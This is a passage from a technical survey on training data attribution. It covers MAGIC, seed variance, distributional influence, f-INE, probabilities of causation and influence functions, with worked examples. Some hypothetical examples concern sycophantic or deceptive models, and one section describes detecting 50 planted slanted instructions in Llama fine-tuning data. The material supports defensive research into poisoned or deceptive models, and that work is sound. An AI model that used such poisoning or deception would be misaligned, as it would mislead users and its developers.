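MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each measurement. Explaining the average score on 1,000 questions takes only one backward pass, because the average is a single measurement, but explaining each answer separately takes 1,000 passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by using each one to measure a weighted mixture of questions, then estimating the effects on individual questions from a limited number of mixtures.

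Gemma-2B and GPT-2 had finished pre-training before these experiments began, so the results concern the effects of fine-tuning data on a fixed pre-trained model. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can't use the method on earlier stages of a model's training if its developer released only the final parameters.

### Why training must respond smoothly

Adding up separate effects works only if the measurement responds smoothly to the weights on the data. If lowering a weight by 1% changes the measurement by 0.1 points, lowering it by 2% should change it by about 0.2. Engstrom and colleagues check this by training three times, once with the original weights, once with a small change to them, and once with double that change. A sycophancy score that goes from 31.0% to 31.1% to 31.2% is responding smoothly. If it goes from 31.0% to 31.1% to 29.4%, the slope at the original weights doesn't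 reliably predict the effect of even small changes.

Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through ordinary training, the gradients were often infinite and generally did not help improve the training set-up. Ilyas and Engstrom add that no method that sums the effects of separate examples can predict well when training is not smooth, and nearly all known attribution methods sum effects in this way.

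A developer can often alter training to make it smoother. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant to the formula that sets the size of each step in the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates. A developer can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the attribution then leaves out the data from those steps. If the developer had already trained the model with a procedure that was not smooth, an attribution from a smoothed version describes a different model.

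Training is especially sensitive to small changes early on. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that were identical except for a slight perturbation to one of them, using the same batches and random choices for both. A tiny change to a single weight near the start reliably led the two networks to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. The researchers judged whether the solutions differed partly by mixing the two finished networks' weights in varying proportions and checking whether the loss rose in between.

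Some of their perturbations imitated an extra training step, which makes the result relevant to changes in the data. Deleting a document near the start of pre-training could send the run to a different solution, but so could a meaningless nudge of similar size. The document would then have a definite effect in that run, yet its content might have little to do with the effect. Fixing the random choices meets Hadamard's requirement of a single answer without guaranteeing that the answer is stable. (Two solutions that differ in this way may still flatter users equally often, so the finding does not show how far behaviour would vary.)

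Pre-trained networks were far more stable than newly initialised ones, although further pre-training made some language models less stable. Single-run attribution is therefore better justified for fine-tuning data than for the first documents a model sees.

### What happens to the empty place

"The same data order" is ambiguous once an example has gone. Suppose a batch has four examples. On its own, z would raise a certain weight by 8, and each of the others would raise it by 2. With z present, the average step is 3.5. The developer can treat the empty place in several ways:

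- **Down-weighting:** z stays in place with a weight of zero and the total is still divided by four, giving a step of 1.5.
- **Skipping:** the program averages over the three remaining examples, giving a step of 2.
- **Refilling:** another example takes the place. If that example would lower the weight by 4, the step is 0.5.

The effect of z on this step is therefore 2, 1.5 or 3. The differences would be much smaller in a batch of thousands, but early training could amplify them. Filling z's place by moving every later example forward would also change all the later batches. Even reusing the seed may not preserve the order, because removing one item from a list usually changes how a program shuffles the rest.

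MAGIC uses down-weighting, which fits Pearl's instruction to change the equations as little as possible, since it sets one example's weight to zero and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Lewis's account allows several worlds to be equally close, and a counterfactual is then true only if it holds in all of them. If the three treatments count as equally close, "z raised the weight at this step" is true, but "z raised it by 2" is not.

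### Influence that changes during training

A single total for an example's influence over the whole run can hide when the example mattered. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learned the features of various animals and plants. It learned broad distinctions first. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow", because both are animals. Once it began to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" made its predictions for "sparrow" worse.

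The researchers estimated these influences from how the losses on different examples varied together across many slightly altered copies of the network. They then checked the pattern by retraining without one example and comparing the losses throughout training. In another experiment, they removed an example only for short periods, and the removal did the most damage when the example's estimated influence was at its peak.

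Influence also changed sign in Pythia language models. At first, training on opening brackets and similar marks helped the models learn the closing ones, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed. In a separate small language model, giving extra weight to repeated patterns in text sped up the learning of a mechanism for continuing them. The extra weight helped much more when the mechanism was beginning to form than it did earlier.

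Lee and colleagues warn that opposite contributions may cancel when a method adds them up over the run. Suppose an example raises the final sycophancy score by 5 points through its early appearances and lowers it by 5 through its late ones. Its total effect is zero, which is the right answer if the developer wants to know the effect of deleting it from the whole run. But removing only the early appearances could reduce sycophancy by about 5 points. MAGIC calculates each step's contribution before adding them up, so a developer could keep them separate. But those contributions all concern the finished model, while Lee and colleagues also measured influence on the model at each stage of training.

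### Whether the answer carries over to another run

A developer who plans to train again with new random choices needs to know whether the attribution will still hold. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with three seeds and otherwise identical settings. The behaviour under study appeared each time, with strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 over 20 test prompts. One attribution score used the direction of each answer's gradient and another used its size. The size score beat chance with the first seed, the direction score with the second, and both with the third.

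Some of this instability came from sampling the answers rather than from the seeds. When the researchers generated new answers from the second model without retraining it, the direction score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer clearly above the chance level of 0.5. A developer who compared only one batch of answers from each model could mistake this sampling noise for a difference between training runs.

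*f-INE* (2025) proposes a method designed to account for training randomness and compares it with LESS, which scores fine-tuning examples by their gradients. For each example, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its scores across three seeds by the size of their average. Over the full dataset, this ratio was on average 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. Stable scores are not necessarily correct, since a method that gave every example the same fixed score would also be stable.

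Ilyas and Engstrom reply that a developer can still average single-run answers. If a method predicts each run accurately, applying it to runs with different seeds and averaging the results accurately predicts the average effect. But a method that predicts the average perfectly may still be wrong about every individual run.

This answers the objection in principle, provided that the single-run predictions are accurate for enough seeds. But each measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so ten seeds would take as much as 30 to 50 training runs. That may be practical when fine-tuning a small model, but hardly when pre-training a large one.

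## Effects averaged over many training runs

A developer can also fully specify an attribution question without choosing a particular run. Changing the dataset changes the distribution of models that training can produce, so the developer can ask how the data affect the distribution of the measurement across runs. The simplest answer is the average effect, which is the mean measurement over many runs with the data minus the mean over many runs without them.

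This approach suits a developer who plans to train again with new random choices.

### Comparing two distributions

Let X be the measurement from a randomly chosen run with the data, and Y the measurement from a randomly chosen run without them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the term distributional influence for any measure of the difference between the distributions of X and Y. They define three versions:

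- **Mean influence** is mean(X) − mean(Y), which is the average effect.
- **Variance influence** is variance(Y) − variance(X), the amount by which removing the data increases the variance between runs.
- **Wasserstein influence** is a distance between the two distributions. With equal numbers of runs, one sorts each set of scores, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and takes the square root of the average squared gap.

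Suppose that without certain data, every run produces a model that flatters users 30% of the time. With the data, half the runs produce a model that flatters users 10% of the time and half produce one that does so 50% of the time. The mean is 30% either way, so the mean influence is zero. The variance influence is −400 squared percentage points, because removing the data eliminates all the variation between runs. The Wasserstein influence is 20 points, because every score with the data is 20 points away from the 30% score without it.

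The data leave the mean unchanged, but every model trained with them behaves differently from every model trained without them. Whether to keep the data depends on how many models the developer can train. A developer who can train several and release the best should keep the data, because the best model will probably flatter 10% of the time instead of 30%. If the developer can train only one, keeping the data could produce a model that flatters either 10% or 50% of the time.

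A training point can also make a model's prediction vary less between training runs. In the two-parameter model, with starting weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the prediction without the training point has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Adding the point raises the mean to 1 and lowers the variance to ½, so the prediction depends less on the starting weights. The point's Wasserstein influence is 1.04, slightly more than its mean influence of 1, because the Wasserstein distance also reflects the change in spread.

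Mlodozeniec and colleagues found similar cases by retraining neural networks. In a small curve-fitting task, the example with the largest Wasserstein influence was not the one with the largest mean influence. Removing it shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. The researchers also ranked random subsets of two larger datasets by each kind of influence. The mean and Wasserstein rankings shared 47% of their top tenth for a network that predicted the strength of concrete and 54% for one that recognised handwritten digits. The mean and variance rankings shared only 8% and 11%, about as much as two unrelated rankings would.

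One can avoid a new set of runs for every change to the data by training models on the full data with many seeds, then using unrolled differentiation to predict where each run would have ended without the data in question. The predicted scores approximate the distribution of Y. Among the methods compared, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well. The methods that need less compute did better on changes in the mean.

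### How many runs an average needs

The average effect can have a definite value even when individual runs vary randomly, but measuring it can take a very large number of runs. Suppose a sycophancy score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, and one training example raises the average score by 0.1 points. With n runs that include the example and n that leave it out, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) points. Reducing it to 0.05 points, half the size of the effect, takes 800 runs of each kind, or 1,600 in all.

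Pairing the runs can greatly reduce this number. If the two runs in each pair share their random choices and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs give the same precision. Pairing changes the variation around the average effect but not the average itself. In the two-parameter model, the difference is negative in 8% of pairs that share a starting point and in about 21% of pairs that don't.

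Testing each model more thoroughly does not replace training more models. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examined 25 training runs of one image generator that differed only in their seeds. Scores on a standard measure of image quality varied 3.2 times as much between runs as between sets of images drawn from the same model. Drawing more images from one model makes its score more precise but does not reduce the variation between models.

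The variation between training runs can be much larger than the effect of a single training example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, using datasets small enough to remove every training image in turn. One dataset, MNIST3, had 150 handwritten digits from three classes, and the other had 500 images from CIFAR-10. They trained ten times on the full data and ten times on each version with one image missing, and saved five late checkpoints from each run, which gave 50 models for each version of the data.

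They then tested whether removing a training image changed the loss on a test image by more than chance would explain. They compared each of the 50 models trained with the image to each of the 50 trained without it, which gave 2,500 differences. They divided the average difference by a standard error calculated from the spread of those differences, and converted the result into a p-value. The table gives the average p-value for a small two-layer network, over all pairs of a training image and a test image.

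| What varied between runs | MNIST3 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Only the make-up of the batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

The starting parameters were the larger source of noise, and more complex models were noisier. On MNIST3, when only the batches varied, the average p-value was 0.025 for the two-layer network, 0.370 with a third layer, and 0.786 for a much larger pre-trained model.

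These averages are only a rough guide to the amount of signal. If removing images had no effect and the test measured the noise correctly, the p-values would average about 0.5. An average of 0.692 suggests that the test overstated the noise, possibly because the models with and without an image came from the same ten starting points, but the test also compared runs from different starting points. It therefore counted differences between starting points as noise, although they largely cancel out of the average effect. On the other hand, the 2,500 differences came from only 100 models, and treating them as independent makes the p-values too small.

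Nguyen and colleagues advised using attribution only where a training example has a consistent effect on the test example across runs. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. The researchers also warned against methods whose scores are steadier than the effects they are meant to estimate. On MNIST3, one method that compares the directions of two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects.

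The advice is sensible for anyone who can do only a few runs, but the other training examples may still have an effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out effects are present but noisy, and that enough runs will reveal them. They used the concrete-strength network to compare the effects predicted by unrolled differentiation with the results of retraining. The correlation was close to zero with one run for each removed example, but it approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the runs with and without each example had independent seeds.

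This may partly explain why none of the attribution methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested had average scores that tracked the average leave-one-out effects. Their ten runs may have been too few to measure those effects, though their methods and networks were also different.

*LoRIF* tested for the same signal in GPT-2 with 2,550 training runs. The researchers chose 50 of the 1,024 training sequences at random, before calculating any attribution scores, so the test did not favour examples that an attribution method rated as important. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and batches, except that removing a sequence reduced its batch from eight sequences to seven.

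They averaged the effects over 50 seeds and checked how well two attribution methods ranked the 50 removals by their effect on each of 487 test passages. The average correlation with the measured rankings was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method (0.353 to 0.377). These intervals account only for the choice of test passages, not the choice of seeds or removed sequences.

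A correlation of about 0.4 is much too low to rank sequences reliably, but it is clear evidence that single sequences have average effects and that the methods partly predict them. Noise left in the 50-seed averages may explain some of the gap from a perfect correlation, and error in the methods explains the rest. Each sequence made up about 0.1% of the data. A pre-training document makes up a far smaller share, so its average effect is probably smaller and probably takes more runs to detect.

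Removing many examples at once usually has a larger effect, but the noise between seeds can still be larger. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that for an image classifier trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, the variance between seeds was typically 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. For two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

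### Influence as a statistical test

Two examples can have the same average effect and still matter differently to a developer. *f-INE* describes a case where removing example A always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing example B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both removals add 0.1 points on average. A developer who trains only once has a 90% chance of doing better by removing A, but one who trains 20 times and keeps the best model has an 88% chance of gaining the full point by removing B.

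The paper proposes defining influence by how easily one can detect that data are missing. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to remove a set of examples S, trains a model, and shows you only the measurement, from which you have to say whether S was in the training data. If you can do no better than chance, S had no detectable influence on the measurement.

A false alarm is saying that S was missing from the training data when it was there, and a miss is failing to notice that S was missing. Demanding stronger evidence reduces false alarms but increases misses. Plotting the lowest achievable miss rate against the false-alarm rate gives a curve that describes the influence of S more fully than an average can. But the curves for two sets of examples can cross, in which case neither set is more influential at every false-alarm rate.

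To get a single ranking, the researchers describe each curve by a number, μ. A set has influence μ if detecting its absence is as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, when both have a standard deviation of 1. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, you would miss 74% of removals if μ were 1 but only 9% if μ were 3. When the measurement varies normally between runs, with the same spread whether or not S is present, the size of μ is just the average effect divided by the standard deviation across seeds. A change of 2 points in sycophancy then has a μ of 2 if the standard deviation is 1 point, and 0.5 if it is 4 points.

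The researchers justify the single number with a theorem from privacy research, where the equivalent problem is determining whether a dataset contained a particular person's record. As the number of nearly identical steps in a training procedure grows, the curve approaches the one for two normal distributions. Real training may not fit this description. In the earlier example, where the data split the runs between 10% and 50% flattery, any score other than 30% shows that the data were present. No finite μ describes this difference, and a single plus or minus sign can't give its direction because flattery falls in some runs and rises in others.

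Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs with S and hundreds without it. The f-INE algorithm instead collects its evidence during one run, with the help of an auxiliary model:

1. After each pass through the data, it measures how closely the gradient on a test example matches the gradients on a random batch that includes S.
2. It repeats the measurement with a random batch that leaves S out.
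3. It subtracts the corresponding values from the auxiliary model, which makes successive measurements less dependent on one another.
4. At the end of training, it tries every threshold for telling the two collections of measurements apart and reports the μ that is largest in size.

The main model trains on S throughout, so the algorithm never measures a model trained without S. The algorithm uses variation between the stages of one run in place of variation between separate runs, and the two could differ considerably.

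The researchers mainly tested whether f-INE could find harmful data they had planted. They added 50 instructions with answers slanted against Joe Biden to a small fine-tuning dataset and trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on the result. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient similarities. f-INE gave one subtly slanted answer a score of 2.64, while LESS gave it 0.04. The answer's gradient similarities had nearly the same mean as those of the batches without it, but the tails of the two distributions differed.

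That result supports looking beyond the mean when searching for suspicious data. It does not show whether μ correctly predicts how much retraining without the instructions would change the model, which a developer needs to know before deleting them.

### What averages leave open about one model

Suppose a developer trains many models and classifies each as deceptive or honest. Of the runs that include a certain dataset, 20% produce a deceptive model, compared with 10% of the runs that leave it out, so the dataset's average effect is 10 percentage points. The developer then examines one of the deceptive models trained on the dataset and wants to know whether it would have been honest without that data.

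Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the share of the deceptive models trained with the dataset that would have been honest if trained in the same runs without it.

The averages do not determine this share. The table covers 100 hypothetical seeds, each with one run that includes the dataset and one that does not. It shows three ways in which 20 of the models trained with the dataset and 10 of those trained without it could be deceptive.

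| Outcome for a seed | Dataset never prevents deception | Outcomes are unrelated | No seed is deceptive both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive with and without the dataset | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Deceptive only with it | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Deceptive only without it | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Honest both ways | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

All three columns have the same average effect. The probability of necessity is at least 0.5, because at most 10 of the 20 deceptive models could have been deceptive without the dataset. It can be as high as 1, because the 10 seeds that are deceptive without the dataset may all be different from the 20 that are deceptive with it.

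Tian and Pearl prove the general rule. If the outcome has probability p with the cause and q without it, and p is at least as large as q, then

(p − q)/p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p

The rule assumes no confounding, meaning that nothing that influences whether a run includes the dataset also influences whether its model is deceptive. A developer can ensure this by randomly assigning seeds to the two versions of the data. The model under investigation must also come from the same training procedure as the experimental runs, and the developer must have no other information suggesting that it is unusual. Finally, the rule treats p and q as known. With 100 runs on each version of the data, an observed rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the bounds would also be uncertain.

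Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible for an illness if exposure more than doubled its risk. When p is more than twice q, the lower bound exceeds 0.5, so the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the illness. The criterion is cautious because the true probability may be much higher.

The probability of necessity equals the lower bound, here 0.5, if the dataset never prevents deception in a run that would otherwise have produced it. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". It often seems reasonable for poisons but is harder to justify for training data. Even in the two-parameter model, a training point that raises the prediction on average lowers it from some starting points. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) obtains exact values by assuming either no prevention or conditional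 independence, but warns that both assumptions may fail in practice.

More knowledge about the runs can narrow the range without such assumptions, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to use partial knowledge of how causes are connected. Suppose half the runs began from one pre-trained model and half from another. Of the models built on the first, 40% are deceptive when trained with the dataset and none are without it. Of those built on the second, none are deceptive with the dataset and 20% are without it. The overall rates are still 20% and 10%, but every deceptive model trained with the dataset came from the first pre-trained model and would not have been deceptive without the dataset, so the probability of necessity is 1. The breakdown also shows that the dataset prevents deception in models built on the second pre-trained model,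 which can't be seen from the overall rates.

Repeating the run with the same random choices but without the dataset would show whether the dataset caused that particular model's behaviour. Bounds are useful when the records are missing or a second run would cost too much.

Even an exact account of which documents caused one model's behaviour can mislead a developer who wants to fix the next model. If early training is sensitive enough, removing any document may change which seeds produce deceptive models. Suppose 20% of seeds produce a deceptive model when the training data includes a certain harmless document, 20% do when it is left out, and each seed's outcome in one case is independent of its outcome in the other. The document's probability of necessity, meaning the chance that a deceptive model trained with it would have been honest without it, is then 0.8. Yet deleting the document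 would leave the share of deceptive models at 20%.

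## Influence functions and the question they answer

Measuring a single-run effect requires a complete record of the run, and measuring an average effect requires many runs. An influence function estimates an example's contribution using only the finished model and the training data. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how much one observation affects a fitted model. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, credit Koh and Liang with bringing them to deep learning in 2017.

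The formula is meant to approximate the leave-one-out effect, and it does for simple models. For neural networks, it often estimates a different quantity, which researchers have described in several ways.

### Deriving the formula

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and let ℓ(θ) be the loss on one of them, z. Multiplying z's loss by 1 − ε changes the training problem to minimising

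J(θ) − (ε/N) ℓ(θ)

so ε = 0 is the original problem and ε = 1 removes z. Each step of the derivation adds an assumption:

1. **A unique minimum.** For every ε, one parameter setting θ(ε) has the lowest loss, and training always finds it. In particular, retraining without z would produce θ(1).
2. **Convergence.** The model under study is exactly at its minimum, θ(0). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) − (ε/N) ∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0 for every ε.
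3. **An invertible Hessian.** The loss curves upwards in every direction around θ(0). By the implicit function theorem, a result about equations whose solutions depend on an adjustable number, the minimum then moves smoothly as ε rises from zero. Differentiating the equation in step 2 gives its initial speed, dθ/dε = (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ, where H is the Hessian of J.
4. **A small change.** The minimum keeps moving at its initial speed until ε reaches 1.

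Removing z then changes the measurement m by approximately

(1/N) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

with everything evaluated at the finished model. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which removing z pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns that push into a movement, which is long in directions where the loss is nearly flat and short where it is steep. Multiplying by ∇m, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the change in the measurement. Published influence scores usually have the opposite sign and omit 1/N, so a positive score means that giving z more weight would raise the measurement.

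The implicit function theorem needs only a local minimum. Uniqueness matters for the interpretation, because without it the formula may follow one minimum while retraining ends at another.

Some simple models meet the first three assumptions, and the formula then works well for small changes. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested it on two small classification tasks, using logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights, and found that its results differed very little from those of retraining. The clothing classifier that Li and colleagues used also has a single minimum. They compared the formula's ranking of examples with the exact effects of giving each example extra weight, and the agreement fell as the extra weight grew, because the assumption that the change was small failed while the others still held.

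### What the formula gives for the two-parameter model

The formula is undefined for the two-parameter model. The model's loss is (w1 + w2 − 2)², the measurement is w1, and training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). All four entries of the Hessian are 2. The loss curves along (1, 1) but is flat along (1, −1), so the Hessian has no inverse, which the formula needs.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to the diagonal of the Hessian. This makes the matrix invertible, but the result is still wrong. The model fits its training point perfectly, so the gradient of the point's loss is zero. The damped formula multiplies the inverse by this gradient, so it gives an influence of zero. But removing the point and retraining from (0, 0) changes the prediction from 1 to 0.

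Adding a penalty on the squared weights, 0.1(w1² + w2²), to the loss removes the flat direction. The loss then has one minimum, at about (0.952, 0.952), and the Hessian is invertible. The gradient of the point's own loss is now −0.19 in each weight, because the penalty prevents a perfect fit. Dividing by the curvature along (1, 1), which is 4.2, gives a predicted change of −0.045 in each weight when the point is removed. The true change is −0.95, because without the point the penalty sets both weights to zero.

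The table gives the prediction at (1, 0) between these extremes, when the training point has less than its full weight. Training always starts from (0, 0) and continues until the loss stops falling.

| Weight of the training point | Prediction, no penalty | Prediction, penalty of 0.1 | Formula's estimate, penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.930 |
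| 0.05 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.907 |

With no penalty, the model eventually fits the point perfectly however small the point's weight is, so the prediction stays at 1 until the weight reaches zero and then jumps to 0. This violates Hadamard's continuity condition, and no method that extrapolates from a slight change in weight can detect the jump. The penalty turns the jump into a steep slope, but that slope is far from the weight at which we evaluate the formula.

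The example is extreme because one point makes up the entire dataset. With 100 copies of the point and the same penalty, removing one copy changes the prediction by −0.000458, and the formula gives −0.000454. The formula is also more accurate with a stronger penalty. If the penalty is 10 instead of 0.1, removing the only point changes the prediction by −0.167, and the formula gives −0.139.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton approximation

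A neural network's loss can have directions of negative curvature as well as flat ones, because training usually stops before reaching a minimum. Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton approximation to H, I is the identity matrix and λ is the damping.

The loss is curved in the parameters both because it is a nonlinear function of the network's outputs and because the outputs are nonlinear functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only the curvature from the first source and treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, the curvature given by the resulting matrix, G, is never negative. Damping adds a positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which makes it positive everywhere and ensures that the matrix has an inverse.

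The amount of damping, λ, can change which example ranks first. Suppose the gradients of two examples, A and B, each lie along a single direction, with curvature 4 for A's direction and 0.01 for B's. Multiplying each gradient by the gradient of the measurement gives 3 for A and 1 for B. The scores are then 3/(4 + λ) for A and 1/(0.01 + λ) for B. With λ = 0.1, B ranks first with 9.1 to A's 0.73, but with λ = 10, A ranks first with 0.21 to B's 0.10.

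*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) explains that dividing by the curvature reduces the contribution of directions in which a small step would greatly change the model's existing predictions. An example therefore scores highly if giving it more weight would raise the measurement without changing much else. As the damping grows, this correction fades, and the ranking approaches one based only on how well each example's gradient aligns with the measurement's gradient.

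### A local adjustment to the finished model

Bae and colleagues asked which training problem the damped formula would solve correctly. Their answer is the proximal Bregman response function, which gives the parameters that minimise

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (ε/N) ℓ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ stands for the finished model's parameters, whether or not training has converged, and the sum runs over all the training examples. Each term has its own role:

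- Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new prediction on example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. With squared error, it is just the squared difference between the two predictions.
- The term −(ε/N) ℓ(θ) rewards a higher loss on z, and so pushes the model to unlearn it.
- The last term, which comes from the damping, penalises distance from the finished model's parameters.

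The objective describes adjusting an existing model slightly to unlearn z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. It does not reward a better fit to the other examples' correct answers, which is the main aim of retraining. In the two-parameter model without a weight penalty, the best adjustment is to stay at (1, 1), so the damped formula's answer of zero is exactly right for this problem.

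Bae and colleagues then divided the distance between retraining and the formula into five parts by moving from one to the other in stages:

1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at the finished model's parameters instead of the original starting parameters. In the two-parameter model this is the whole discrepancy. Someone who deletes the point and continues training from (1, 1) has nothing left to learn from, so the weights stay put.
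2. The proximity gap comes from the damping term, which holds the parameters near their current values.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman divergence. If training stopped early, continuing without z would change the model mostly because it had trained for longer, and the replacement removes that effect.
4. Linearisation error comes from treating the response to the change as a straight line.
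5. Solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

They call the first three "gaps" and the last two "errors", because a gap is a difference between two questions and an error is a wrong answer to one. The two-parameter model with a penalty of 0.1 has no gaps, and the whole discrepancy between −0.95 and −0.045 is linearisation error.

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and measured each part by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data. The gaps were larger than the errors in every neural network, from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, where non-convergence contributed the most. In most of the networks, the gaps were at least ten times larger.

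Their further tests show that more damping makes the inverse easier to compute and the straight-line approximation more accurate, but also widens the proximity gap. A developer can therefore make the formula more accurate, but only as an estimate of something further from the result of retraining. Removing more examples at once increased both the linearisation error and the warm-start gap.

Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not depend on predicting the exact result of retraining. They add that retraining without z can be a worse guide than influence functions if its result mostly reflects extra training time. This is a fair defence of using influence functions to sort data, but a developer who plans to delete examples and train a new model needs to know what retraining would do.

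### Further training as the standard

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, object that the Bregman objective was designed to be close to influence functions. They prefer to compare the formula with an ordinary procedure that anyone who has the model could carry out.

They begin with what the investigator has. A developer may be able to rerun the training procedure or may have saved parameters from several points in the run. Someone who downloads an open model often has only the final parameters. Wei and colleagues argue that an investigator in that position cannot measure what an example contributed in the past, but can measure how sensitive the model is to the example now. They propose doing so as follows:

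1. Continue training the finished model on the full dataset.
2. Start again from the finished model and continue training on the dataset without z.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second, which removes the effect of extra training alone.
4. Repeat with different random orders of the data and average the differences.

If further training is brief, approximating the loss as quadratic around the finished model gives the damped formula. The derivation doesn't require a unique minimum or a converged model, but the damping λ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative curvature. If that curvature is −0.5, for example, λ must be above 0.5. If the model has not converged, the derivation also produces a term for how further training would change z's gradient. Existing methods leave this term out.

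The match was weaker in practice than the derivation suggests. Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one set of film reviews, averaging over 100 random orders. Multiplying the gradients of z and the measurement matched further training best at first, but the match weakened as training continued. Influence functions gave a steadier match but never reached the simpler method's peak. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tables.

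Averaging over more random orders improved the match in every case, although 10 or 20 orders gave most of the improvement. The formula is therefore closer to an average over possible continuations of training than to any single one.

### The limit of a long training run

Bae and Wei both start with the finished model and ask how it would respond to a change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reach the same formula by analysing the training run that produced the model.

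In unrolled differentiation, each step multiplies the response r by I − ηH and, if z is in the batch, adds (η/B)∇ℓ. Since z appears in a fraction B/N of batches, the average addition is (η/N)∇ℓ. Once the parameters have nearly stopped moving, the response settles where the addition balances the shrinkage:

ηHr = (η/N) ∇ℓ, so r = (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

This is the same as the influence formula. The curvature gradually removes the effects of z's early appearances, so a method that ignores the order of the data can approximate one that follows every training step.

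Flat directions have no curvature to shrink the effects of early training, so those effects may persist. The limit in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' theorem therefore has two parts: the influence formula, applied only to directions in which the loss curves, and a remainder in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. They assume that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, that training approaches a local minimum quickly enough, and that z's loss has no slope along the flat directions at the minimum. If the run instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, they expect the response to grow without limit.

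The theorem was checked on a network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and the remainder in the flat directions contributed almost nothing to the measurements. It is uncertain whether the same holds for large language models, since developers usually stop training them well before they converge.

This account connects the formula to the original run without a uniqueness assumption, but it still concerns a slight reduction in z's weight. In the two-parameter model, slightly reducing the point's weight has almost no effect on the result of a long run, so unrolled differentiation, and therefore MAGIC, would also miss the jump that occurs when the point is removed completely.

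Mlodozeniec and colleagues also treat training as a random draw of parameters, concentrated where the loss is lowest. They ask how to shift each draw so that together they approximate the distribution that training with slightly less weight on z would produce. Under further assumptions, the influence formula gives the best such shift for small changes in that weight. The formula can therefore replace unrolled differentiation for estimating an average effect from models trained with several seeds.

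### Covariance among nearby models

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by looking at many models close to the finished one. They define the influence of z on the measurement as

−Cov(ℓ(θ), m(θ))

where the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, is taken over a cloud of parameter settings around the finished model. If the nearby models that predict z better also tend to flatter more, z's loss and the flattery score move in opposite directions. The covariance is then negative and the influence positive.

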